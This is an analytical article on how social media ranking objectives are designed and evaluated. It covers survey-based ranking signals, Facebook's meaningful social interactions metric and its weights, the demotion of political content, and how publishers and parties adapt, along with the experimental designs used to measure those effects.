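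|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for similar posts | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the new question made a significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a simple model to predict whether a given user would say "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. If $\hat p$ is that predicted probability, the ranking score becomes

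$$\text{score}_{\text{new}} = \text{score}_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}(\hat p > 0.76) - \beta\,\mathbf{1}(\hat p < 0.38)\,(0.38 - \hat p)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and engineers tune $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A video with a high probability gets a fixed bonus, while one with a low probability loses more the lower it falls. In between, the score stays the same. The thresholds reflect how far the team trusted the model. About 80% of predictions above the upper one are correct, but only about 60% of those below the lower one.

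In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026 points. Reports of content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%. On a service with a billion sessions a day, a 0.03% increase would add 300,000, so a company might well want it, but the effect is very small next to the five-point gain in prediction.

The two results measure different things. Someone who says she'll return tomorrow may know that she opens the app every morning, and someone who says she won't may be about to go on holiday. Both answers predict behaviour well, but the video didn't cause either. The A/B test isolates the effect of ranking, which was small, at least over two weeks.

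The question also asks people to predict what they will do, which is not quite the same as asking what they value. A person who regrets her evenings on the app can truthfully answer "very likely". Bakhshi and colleagues use the phrase "long-term user value" in their title, but in the version published in 2026 they acknowledge that next-day predictions and a 14-day experiment do not establish longer-term effects. The drop in reports and "not interested" clicks is better evidence that users benefited.

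### Stated and revealed preference

Survey answers are stated preferences, or what people say they want when asked, while clicks and watch time are revealed preferences, or what people's choices imply they want. People who design ranking systems disagree about which is the better guide to what users value.

One argument for relying on behaviour over surveys is that people give up time to watch a video but nothing to praise one. They may answer a survey as the person they would like to be, for example by recommending documentaries when they usually watch football. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can experiment with wording until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose its "good for the world" question, later the basis of a "bad for the world" model, because the answers correlated with misinformation.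 People also keep returning to feeds that rank by predicted engagement, which suggests that their behaviour has something to do with what they value.

But a choice reveals a preference only if the person knew what she was choosing, and people click on a video before they have watched it. It can also be hard to tell what an action means. In AI Podcast Clips' *YouTube Algorithm Basics*, Goodrow recalls asking why someone had subscribed to a channel without wanting more of its videos. The answer was that he wanted to give the creator "a high five". Some people share nearly everything they watch, including videos they rate one or two stars.

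People can also want things that they wish they didn't. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the platform's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models users with such inconsistent preferences, and compares some content to junk food, which people consume in quantities that do them little good. High retention doesn't prove that users value a platform, because people who can't stop using it also come back.

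The same paper suggests using both, by checking whether changes that raise engagement also raise survey ratings. Where they do, behaviour is a good guide, and there is plenty of data on it. If ratings fall as engagement rises, the company should rely on engagement less. This seems the most sensible way to combine them, because surveys are far better at measuring averages than at predicting one person's answer. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the average of 10,000 independent answers is accurate to about 0.02 stars. However, averaging doesn't correct for a badly worded question or people's wish to look good. An outside trial has also tested ranking tweets by stated preference, which gives a more direct comparison.

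In practice, platforms often still judge survey-based ranking by how it changes users' behaviour. Meta judged both of its survey models partly by whether they raised retention, and the workshop's participants said that some surveys did not correlate with retention at all. If a question captured people's regret accurately, but using it in ranking made them visit less, it would fail the launch test even though it made the ranking formula better reflect what users value.

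### Settings that few people change

User controls, such as "see less like this", let people state a preference without waiting for a survey. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users use any control other than following accounts. One platform found that it could increase a control's use up to tenfold through measures such as prompting people or making the control easier to find.

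The number of Instagram users who hide like counts depends heavily on the default. An internal Meta document from 2021, which Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit, reported that only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when Instagram hid them by default. This display setting has no direct effect on ranking, but it shows how defaults can distort measures of what users want. Estimated demand for hiding the counts would be under 1% based on who opts in, and almost fifty times higher based on who doesn't opt out. The 35% figure also implies that about 65% of people switched the counts back on, so laziness alone can't explain the low uptake of controls. Some people evidently don't want the change, and others may never have found the setting.

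A rarely used control can still improve everyone's feed, just as a rarely answered survey can. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but it still trained a model to predict dislikes, using signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Adding that model to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. However, people choose when to use a control, and some report or block others to suppress posts they oppose. Platforms have responded by capping the influence of these signals. A random survey is harder to abuse because people can't volunteer for it.

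During 2026, Meta made its controls accept plain language. In February it introduced Dear Algo on Threads, its text-based app. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and describes what they want to see more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the example of asking for more posts during a live basketball game. The request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, so it suits a passing interest better than a lasting one. Because anyone can read the post, people will probably avoid making requests that embarrass them.

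Facebook followed in October with a chatbot prompt for its main feed and Reels, where users can add or remove topics in their own words. Participants in the workshop had discussed this idea two years earlier. Some thought generative AI could make controls flexible enough for people to use, while others doubted that users who ignore a button would write a full sentence. Social Media Today predicted that people wouldn't use a similar Instagram feature.

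Facebook's update also tries to get around the problem by asking users a follow-up question. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that when someone clicks "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, the app may ask what they liked or disliked. This is close to an item-level survey, except that the only people who answer are the few who had already clicked a button.

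## Facebook's meaningful social interactions metric

In 2018 Facebook tried to make its feed more valuable to users by changing which of their actions counted most in ranking. It still ranked posts by predicted behaviour, but under the new metric a five-word comment could earn thirty times as much credit as a like. Leaked memos describe how employees chose these weights, what happened after the launch, and how staff revised the weights over the next few years.

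### Two motives

Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the News Feed, Facebook's main feed, would favour posts that start conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being, writing that he expected time spent on Facebook to go down. Research had found that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people than interacting with others. A month earlier, Facebook had argued in *Hard Questions* (2017) that a person's health and happiness rely heavily on the strength of their relationships.

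A second motive within the company was concern about falling engagement. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, published in The Wall Street Journal in 2021, reported that likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017. Original posts had been declining for years despite Facebook's efforts to stop the decline, and employees feared that people would eventually leave. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect that video and other professional content was part of the problem.

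Improving well-being and reversing the decline in engagement were compatible motives. Both gave Facebook reason to blame professional video for crowding out friends, and to show more posts from friends. An employee combined the two motives in an internal training video, saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." But they required different tests of success. Facebook would have to ask people how they were doing to find out whether the change improved their well-being, while it only had to count comments, as the new metric did, to find out whether the change reversed the decline in engagement.

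### Choosing the weights

Facebook decided on the new goal in November 2017 and had a first version of the metric by the end of December. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note of December 21 whose writers asked how rigorous science could determine how much a like should count relative to a comment "in a little over one month".

The metric drew partly on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

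The team also analysed experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many extra original posts people would write after each kind of feedback. This is a sensible way to find out what keeps people posting, which was the business problem, but it provides little evidence of whether the commenter, or anyone reading the exchange, found it meaningful.

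Metz gives these values for the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Under this rule, "Congratulations, what a beautiful baby" and "You people are absolute idiots" were both worth 30 points. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 if they were members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

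Press accounts of the leaked documents disagree on some details. Hagey and Horwitz give an RSVP 30 points, while CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* lists ordinary comments at 15. All three accounts agree on the values for likes, reactions and plain reshares, and that the top score was 30.

The survey's finding about reshares may explain why a plain reshare earned only 5 points, while one with a few added words earned 30. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked quite limited because the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook replied that it had done a significant amount of research and had run three tests before launch, trying the new scale at various strengths on a subset of users. Like other tests of that kind, these tests couldn't show how publishers would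 respond.

### The metric and the ranking formula

Hagey and Horwitz describe these points as a system for measuring success, which is more careful than calling them the weights in Facebook's ranking formula, as people often do. The metric counts actions users have already taken, so the company can tell whether a new feature raised the total, whereas the ranking formula uses predictions.

The obvious way to raise the metric is to predict each action and weight each prediction by the points the metric gives that action. Facebook's ranking seems to have come close to this for at least one action. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that the algorithm had treated an emoji reaction as five times as valuable as a like since 2017. But employees could change the metric's points without changing the ranking weights, and vice versa. *Here's What the Facebook Papers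 Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, catalogues leaked files that include memos about what the metric should count and separate announcements of changes to ranking.

Suppose Facebook shows each of two posts 1,000 times, and that interactions between friends have a multiplier of 1:

| | Friend's photo of a new baby | Stranger's political post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 | 20 |
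| Emoji reactions | 20 "love" | 30 "angry" |
| Plain reshares | 0 | 10 |
| Significant comments | 4 | 30 |
| Points before the multiplier | 320 | 1,120 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 0.3 |
| MSI | 320 | 336 |

The political post scores slightly higher than the photo, even though the multiplier removes 70% of its points. About 80% of its score comes from comments, and the total would be the same if every comment were an insult. If the ranking formula used the same points and its predictions were accurate, the expected scores per viewing would be 0.32 for the photo and 0.336 for the political post, so the political post would rank first.

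### Engagement after the launch

By the company's business measures, the change mostly worked. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, time spent on the platform fell as Zuckerberg had predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. One memo also reported that users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and that such posts were more trustworthy.

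Metz describes an internal review from November 2019 that differs on time spent. It lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that increased in 2018, along with revenue and daily users. Both accounts could be right if people spent more time in the feed and less on other parts of Facebook, such as videos. The two accounts may also describe different tests.

The benefits varied by country. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and staff thought they could make up the loss by recommending more video. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and video, so in some places it had returned to the kind of content it had blamed for the problem. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased sessions effectively and that working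 on public content ranking was a better strategy.

Researchers also began to doubt that comments were a sign of meaningful interaction. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. BuzzFeed's chief executive had already complained that the formula rewarded divisive posts, and European political parties made similar complaints the following spring. A December 2019 report, quoted by CBS News, said that people who commented to express dissatisfaction did not know the system would count this as meaningful engagement and show them more of the same.

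### Worse feeds, satisfied users and unchanged well-being

The survey results seem to conflict. In the summer of 2018, data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. Cunningham and colleagues cite a holdout test from the same year in which MSI ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. They also cite a survey of 100,000 people that compared users of the new ranking with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being.

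The summer surveys and the holdout measure different things. Someone who says her feed has got worse is comparing it with her memory of last year's feed, so her answer reflects everything that changed in between. The surveys therefore can't show that MSI caused the decline people reported. A holdout compares two groups of people at the same moment. If publishers start writing angrier posts for the whole service, both groups will see some of them. Both may then think their feeds have got worse, while the difference between the groups stays close to zero.

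The gain in satisfaction was also tiny. If 20% of the holdout gave the top rating, a 0.5% increase would bring the share to 20.1%, or one more person in every thousand. A larger number of people could have become slightly less satisfied at the same time, because a count of top ratings doesn't include changes lower on the scale. Later analyses of feed satisfaction, relevance and whether the feed showed people who mattered to the user found effects that were barely significant or not significant, despite large samples.

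General well-being depends on health, money, family and much else, so one app's ranking would have to matter a great deal to change it. Still, if Facebook divided the 100,000 people evenly and their answers were independent, the margin of error on the difference was about 0.012 standard deviations, so an average benefit or harm much larger than that would probably have shown up. Zuckerberg's public reason for the change therefore has little support in Facebook's own data, at least over six months. The internal reason has more support, since the decline in comments did slow.

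### Reducing the weight of anger

At first every emoji reaction earned the same 5 points. This caused trouble where people used an emoji in an unexpected way. In Myanmar, according to a December 2019 note, people took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

The weight on "angry" reactions was the bigger concern. In November 2019 a Facebook researcher reported that shares and "angry" and "haha" reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality political news and anti-vaccine posts. People also react with "angry" to accurate reports of injustice, but the correlation was strong enough to make it hard to justify weighting the reaction five times as heavily as a like.

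CBS News found that Facebook cut the weight of an "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5 in January 2020 and to zero that September. According to a July proposal that Metz quotes, the team had consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable", so public relations played some part in the final choice. The same round of changes removed deleted comments and single-character comments from the metric.

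In the example above, setting anger to zero would reduce the stranger's political post from 336 points to 291. The post would then rank below the baby photo, but only because the two were nearly tied before the change. It would lose only 13% of its score because nearly all its points come from comments. Employees also worked on comments. Cameron and colleagues list memos about excluding bullying and "engagement bait" from the metric, and one about whether a comment made of a sticker deserved its weight. For each of these exclusions, someone has to notice a particular kind of worthless comment and define it.

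### Credit for what happens down the chain

Facebook's formula also gave a post credit for what other people might do with it. Employees called this term "downstream MSI". When a user reshares a post, her friends see it, and some of them may comment on it or reshare it again. The system predicted this later activity and moved the post up in her feed if it expected a lot. In outline:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k\,p_k(u,i) + w_D\,D(u,i)$$

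The first part is the usual weighted sum of predictions about user $u$ and item $i$. $D(u,i)$ is the interaction the system predicts further along the chain if it shows $i$ to $u$, and $w_D$ is the weight on $D(u,i)$.

Suppose a user's own likely actions on a post are worth 0.3 points, and there is a 1% chance that she will reshare it to 200 people, each of whom would also generate 0.3 points on average. The expected downstream value is 0.01 × 200 × 0.3 = 0.6 points. If $w_D$ is 1, two thirds of the post's score comes from other people's expected actions. A post can therefore rank high for someone who has little interest in it because it spreads well.

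Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had seen the same pattern on other platforms. It was especially strong for posts with long chains of reshares or high predicted downstream engagement.

Early tests at Facebook showed that reducing the downstream term for political and health posts helped limit the spread of false content. The company made that change in the spring of 2020. The integrity team, which worked to improve the quality and trustworthiness of content, wanted to extend it to all posts, but Zuckerberg would not accept a significant loss of MSI.

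In April 2019 a data scientist proposed targeting chains of reshares more directly, by reducing the spread of "deep reshares", where the viewer is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Social Media Today reports a study that found 38% of views of misinformation in link posts, and 65% in photos, came after two reshares. Only about 20% of views of content from Pages, the accounts that organisations and public figures use, came after two reshares.

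By a rough estimate from these figures, if Facebook halved all views at a depth of two or more and nothing else changed, views of photo misinformation would fall by about a third, views of link misinformation by about a fifth, and views of Page content by a tenth. The drop in misinformation is considerable for a rule that doesn't require anyone to decide which posts are false, though the rule would also slow the spread of useful warnings and good jokes.

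Facebook did use the rule in some emergencies. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, describes a one-month test in most of the countries Facebook considered at greatest risk of violence, excluding the United States. Three groups, together 3% of users, each received one change, and another 1% served as a control. One change slowed posts that were spreading quickly through a chain of reshares, another demoted reshares at a depth of two or more, and the third removed downstream MSI for every post.

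The note favored measures that ignored a post's subject because Facebook's classifier missed a lot of political content in many of these countries. Removing the downstream term only for political posts would do little good if the system didn't recognize them as political. In the comments, an employee wrote that Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had found this effective against inflammatory content.

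### Facebook's defence

Facebook defended the metric after the documents became public in September 2021. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimization to some extent, and that the company had an integrity team to deal with this. Any objective can be exploited, but by the reporters' account, the integrity team had found a cause in the formula, and the company applied the fix to only part of the feed.

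In FOX Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from the same period, adds that polarization had fallen in a number of countries where social media use was high. These are good answers to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization. Facebook's researchers, however, had reached the narrower conclusion that the formula rewarded outrage and that publishers and political parties had adjusted to it. Long-run trends in polarization don't contradict that conclusion.

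The memo also puts the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at about 0.05%. This figure measures how well the company enforced its rules, but much of what worried the researchers was ordinary nastiness that broke no rules.

The company's claim about well-being is more doubtful. Facebook repeated in 2021 that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for people than the alternative. Even if that is right, the metric also gave points for arguing with strangers, and the company's own survey of 100,000 people had found no improvement in well-being.

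Facebook had a better case when it told Metz that MSI wasn't a "sea change". Likes, comments and shares had already counted in ranking, and the high weight on emoji reactions dates from 2017. This makes it harder to blame the new metric for everything that went wrong after January 2018, though it is odd for Facebook to play down what Zuckerberg had announced as a major change.

### Ranking politics without comments and shares

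From 2021 Facebook went much further with political content. In February, *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a post that Meta kept updating for four years, announced that Facebook would test ways of showing less politics because users had asked for it. In August, Anna Stepanov and Aastha Gupta wrote that the tests would put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback. Stepanov had earlier led the team that proposed extending the downstream fix.

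In some versions of the 2021 change, "less emphasis" meant that Facebook removed all weight from predicted comments and shares when ranking political content, according to an internal description that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Two other platforms at their workshop also modified their ranking for political and health posts.

In the example, the stranger's political post had 291 points with "angry" reactions counted as zero. Without comments and reshares, only its 20 likes count, and the multiplier for strangers reduces those to 6 points. In practice, other terms, such as predicted survey answers, would make up some of the difference. But a post that depends on argument still loses almost all its points, far more than one that people like without commenting or resharing, which loses little.

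Facebook surveyed people in the tests, and they reported seeing less content that they did not find valuable. In July 2022 it applied the change worldwide. Social Media Today, quoting The Wall Street Journal, reports that politics fell from 6% of feed views around the 2020 election to less than 3%. (The February 2021 post now gives a figure of about 3% too, but Meta edited that number in November 2022, so it doesn't describe the situation before the change.)

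According to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report excerpted by Election Law Blog, Zuckerberg and the board took a blunter approach in late 2021 and decided to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Views of content from publishers that Facebook considered high quality then fell more than views of content from outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022, and users didn't like the result. The company backed away from the most aggressive version. In April 2023, Stepanov and Gupta described a continuing move away from engagement and towards surveys about what people found informative, meaningful or worth their time.

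Because the two policies overlapped, outsiders can measure only their combined effect. For *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected more than five million posts from 40 American news organizations. Average reactions to these posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, a far larger change than any they found around the launch of MSI in 2018. The organizations had not posted less. Over the same period, reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as restaurant chains and sports leagues, rose by 78%, so a general loss of interest in Facebook can't explain the fall.

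That comparison is good evidence that Facebook's treatment of news was responsible, though it can't separate the effect of the comment and share weights from that of everything else Meta did to news in those years. Talaga and colleagues also found that low-quality outlets lost the most, which appears to contradict the internal finding from 2022. The two analyses cover different periods and sort outlets differently, and one counts reactions while the other counts views.

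*A Pretty Blunt Approach* (Giglietto, 2026) uses view counts for Italian politicians' posts. Members of parliament who served throughout the period averaged about 53,400 views per post in early 2021. That average halved around September 2021, ten months before Meta announced that the policy was global. After another drop in January 2023, it was 14,900, 72% below the starting level. The study has no non-political comparison group, and some of the January drop may reflect waning interest after the 2022 election.

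Accounts that Giglietto classifies as extremist, many of them hostile to vaccines and mainstream media, lost only 24% of their views per post. They also posted 61.5% more often, so their total weekly views rose from 43.4 million to 49.3 million. The weekly total for the members of parliament fell from 127.5 million to 25.1 million. If the aim was to make the feed less extreme, reducing views per post was a poor way to do it, because accounts could compensate by posting more.

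### After the reversal of 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would phase political content back in. Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025) reports that the company promised a "more personalized approach", with more recommendations of political posts and more options for people to control how much they see. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated that September, says the company will treat political posts more like other content and may recommend them from accounts a user doesn't follow.

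Talaga and colleagues, whose data end in February 2025, found that reactions to American news posts rose again, especially for low-quality outlets. In Italy, the recovery is visible from March. By November, the members of parliament averaged 34,900 views per post, about 65% of the level before the policy.

Reactions and comments recovered much more than views did. The same politicians averaged 948 reactions per post before the policy and 1,200 after the reversal, while average comments rose from 227 to 370. Their posts got about 18 reactions per thousand views in early 2021 and about 34 in 2025. This would be expected if Facebook now shows political posts to fewer people but picks those most likely to respond. It could also mean that Italians who still follow politics on Facebook have become more passionate about it.

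Meta still predicts comments and shares when it ranks the feed, but it doesn't publish the weights. An outsider in 2026 therefore can't tell how much of the original MSI formula remains, or whether a comment on a political post counts for as much as it did in 2018.

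## How producers adapt to the objective

A new ranking formula first reorders existing posts, but it soon affects what people post too. An editor who sees quarrelsome articles reaching twice as many readers as before can commission more of them without knowing the formula. Producers who don't adapt reach fewer people and may post less, so the mix of content can shift even if nobody tries to exploit the change. The ranking models then train on users' reactions to the new mix, which affects what spreads next.

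Producers can keep adapting to a ranking formula even when it stays the same. In a simulation called *CHASE* (2026), creators repeatedly revised their documents to suit a language model that ranked them. Over 20 rounds, the relationship between a document's rank and its quality changed, although the ranker did not.

Performative prediction is the formal study of predictions that change what they predict. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020. Machine learning normally assumes that a model's training data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction the distribution, $D(\theta)$, depends on the parameters $\theta$ of the model in use, because people respond to that model. A model $\theta^*$ is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it brought about gives the same model back:

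$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z \sim D(\theta^*)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's error on data point $z$. If people respond weakly enough, and the error function is well behaved, repeated retraining settles on a stable model. That model can still have bad effects. Suppose it predicts that hostile posts will draw comments, the formula therefore promotes those posts, and political parties write more of them. The prediction would stay accurate, so the company's accuracy checks would not reveal the problem.

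### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on self-care and animals had trouble spreading. Hagey and Horwitz report that Peretti blamed the new MSI ranking and wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

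In an internal report in April 2019, two Facebook researchers described similar accounts from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed the shift to the algorithm change. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works." The researchers heard much the same from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

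All of these people had an interest in the matter. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had reason to want the change undone. A party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to blame an algorithm instead of its own strategists. The Polish figure is also one team's estimate of its own output, not a published count. In Spain, the conflict over Catalan independence could have made politics angrier under any ranking formula.

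Complaints about Facebook's ranking also differed. Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign, thought talk of a "healthy" feed was cover for suppressing conservative posts. He dated the problem to mid-2017, before the meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric existed.

Still, it isn't flattering for a party to admit that four fifths of its posts are negative, and parties in several countries described the same incentive. Their testimony is good evidence that producers believed the formula rewarded attacks and that some acted on that belief, but we can infer little from it about how much political content changed overall.

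### Counts of posts, shares and visits

Negative posts had an advantage on Facebook well before 2018. *Unleash Britain's Potential (To Go Negative)* (Rossini, Southern and colleagues, 2023) cites studies of Austria's 2013 election and Hungary's 2014 election in which negative posts drew more comments and shares, but negativity had little or no effect on likes. The parties' story is more believable because MSI weighted comments far above likes, which increased the reward for posts that already drew more comments.

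It is harder to establish whether parties responded with more attacks. Rossini and colleagues classified 3,560 Facebook posts by British parties and their leaders, and found more attacks in the 2019 general election campaign than in 2017. But they had predicted this increase for reasons unrelated to Facebook's formula. The dispute over Brexit had deepened, and scholars had described the 2017 campaign as hopeful. The study has no comparison from a platform that kept its formula, so it can't separate the effect of Brexit from that of MSI.

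Baranowski, Ceron and colleagues (2022) examined 8,153 posts by parties in 12 countries during the 2019 European Parliament campaign. Negative posts got more shares, but parties wrote fewer of them than positive or neutral ones, so the Polish party was unusual if its team's estimate was right.

American evidence complicates the idea that negativity increases engagement. *Negativity vs. Incivility* (Kim, 2026) followed 1,493 partisan Facebook Pages over 13 years. Negative posts drew more "angry" reactions but fewer likes and shares, while uncivil posts drew more engagement of several kinds, fairly steadily throughout the period. People running American partisan Pages who wanted reach therefore had more reason to be uncivil than negative. Because people's reactions changed little over the period, the study also suggests that any effect of MSI came from the points Facebook gave to those reactions.

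Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) found in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* that total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more. They say Facebook's ranking may have been responsible. However, Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* dates the start of the shift to late 2018, many months after Facebook introduced MSI. The delay could mean that the parties took time to adapt, or that something else caused the shift.

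A smaller change gives the best evidence of how fast producers adapt. On December 18, 2017, Facebook began demoting "engagement bait", such as posts that beg for likes or shares. In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) compared visits to 136 news sites from Facebook with visits from Twitter, which had not changed its ranking. Visits from Facebook fell by 14% relative to those from Twitter, with the loss concentrated among the newest sites. Sites that were good at search engine optimization seem to have recovered by January. Chiou and Tucker suggest that these sites replaced the bait with something equally effective or found another way to game the formula. However, the data are monthly and only about half of December came after the change, so the dip and recovery may be partly noise.

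The same study found no measurable loss of visits from the MSI change a month later, despite publishers' fears. Its margin of error runs from a 19% fall to a 14% rise, and the data end in March 2018, so the result doesn't contradict the losses that publishers reported for the first half of the year.

### Why an A/B test misses a change in supply

Both groups in an A/B test see posts from the same pool, so a change in what producers make drops out of the comparison.

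Suppose 20% of the posts on a service are hostile, and the old formula shows them in that proportion. The new formula raises their share of a feed by 5 percentage points. The company tests it on 1% of users and then launches it for everyone except a 1% holdout. Producers respond to the launch by making 40% of their posts hostile.

| | Hostile share of feed, old formula | Hostile share of feed, new formula | Measured effect |
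|---|---|---|---|
| Test before launch | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Holdout after launch | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

The measured effect is 5 points in both experiments. But the hostile share of a typical user's feed has risen 25 points, from 20% to 45%, and neither result includes the 20 points that came from producers. Running the holdout for another year wouldn't reveal them. The producers' effect may not cancel out this exactly, since a formula that favours hostile posts may make more use of a larger supply, but the holdout still can't show what the feed would have looked like if the company had never launched the change.

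Users in the test group can also affect the control group directly. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) points out that these users' likes and comments change a post's performance figures, which influence how the system ranks it for everyone else.

### Experiments on producers and separate markets

One remedy is to randomize producers instead of viewers. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Facebook experiment that did this. Facebook picked 2% of producers at random and showed their posts to more of their followers. Compared with another random 2%, these producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments. They also posted 0.19% more, which is about one extra post a year for a producer who posts ten times a week.

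The response in posting volume was very weak, though it varied. When the researchers split producers by the feature that best predicted their response, posting rose by 0.11% in one group and 1.5% in the other. The experiment didn't measure tone or subject, which Peretti and the parties said had changed. A party can go from half negative posts to 80% negative without changing how often it posts.

Facebook put the results to use by giving extra credit in ranking to producers who were likely to respond. Lada and colleagues justify this with a model of two viewers, two producers and two periods. Producer 1 makes a post worth 0.8 to each viewer and then stops regardless. Producer 2's post is worth only 0.5, but she will make another if someone engages with the first. If a benefit in the second period counts for 0.9 of one now, the totals are:

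$$\text{producer 1 shown to both viewers: } 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$$

$$\text{one producer shown to each: } 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9\,(0.5 + 0.5) = 2.2$$

Showing one viewer a worse post now is worthwhile because both viewers then have something to see later. In a related model, *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) finds that ranking purely for user satisfaction can reduce how much creators produce. The supply problem can therefore also arise under formulas that don't reward comments or clicks.

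Experiments on producers have their own weakness because treated and untreated producers compete for the same viewers. Facebook could give 2% of producers a larger audience partly by shrinking the audience of the other 98%, but it couldn't do that for everyone. Testing two complete formulas this way is also awkward, because the company has to rank each group's posts with a different model and then merge the rankings into one feed, as *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) explains.

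*Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues, 2019) describes a design LinkedIn has used to measure how changing some people's feeds affects their contacts. Researchers choose a person, give as many of her contacts as possible the same version of the feed, and measure only her behaviour. In one test, a new feed algorithm reduced engagement by 5% among the people who received it, but they liked, commented and reshared 16% more. People whose contacts had the new algorithm then engaged 3.1% more, even though their own algorithm hadn't changed. An ordinary A/B test would have recorded the 5% loss but not the 3.1% gain.

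The method requires assigning about 10 million people to measure about 200,000. It also works best for effects that appear quickly. Networks change, so LinkedIn advises its teams not to use a set of clusters that is more than a month old, but a publisher might take longer than that to change its style.

A more complete solution is to split the service into separate markets. The company assigns matching fractions of creators and viewers to each group, and viewers see only creators from their own group. Creators in the test group then get all their feedback under the new formula, so they have a reason to adapt to it.

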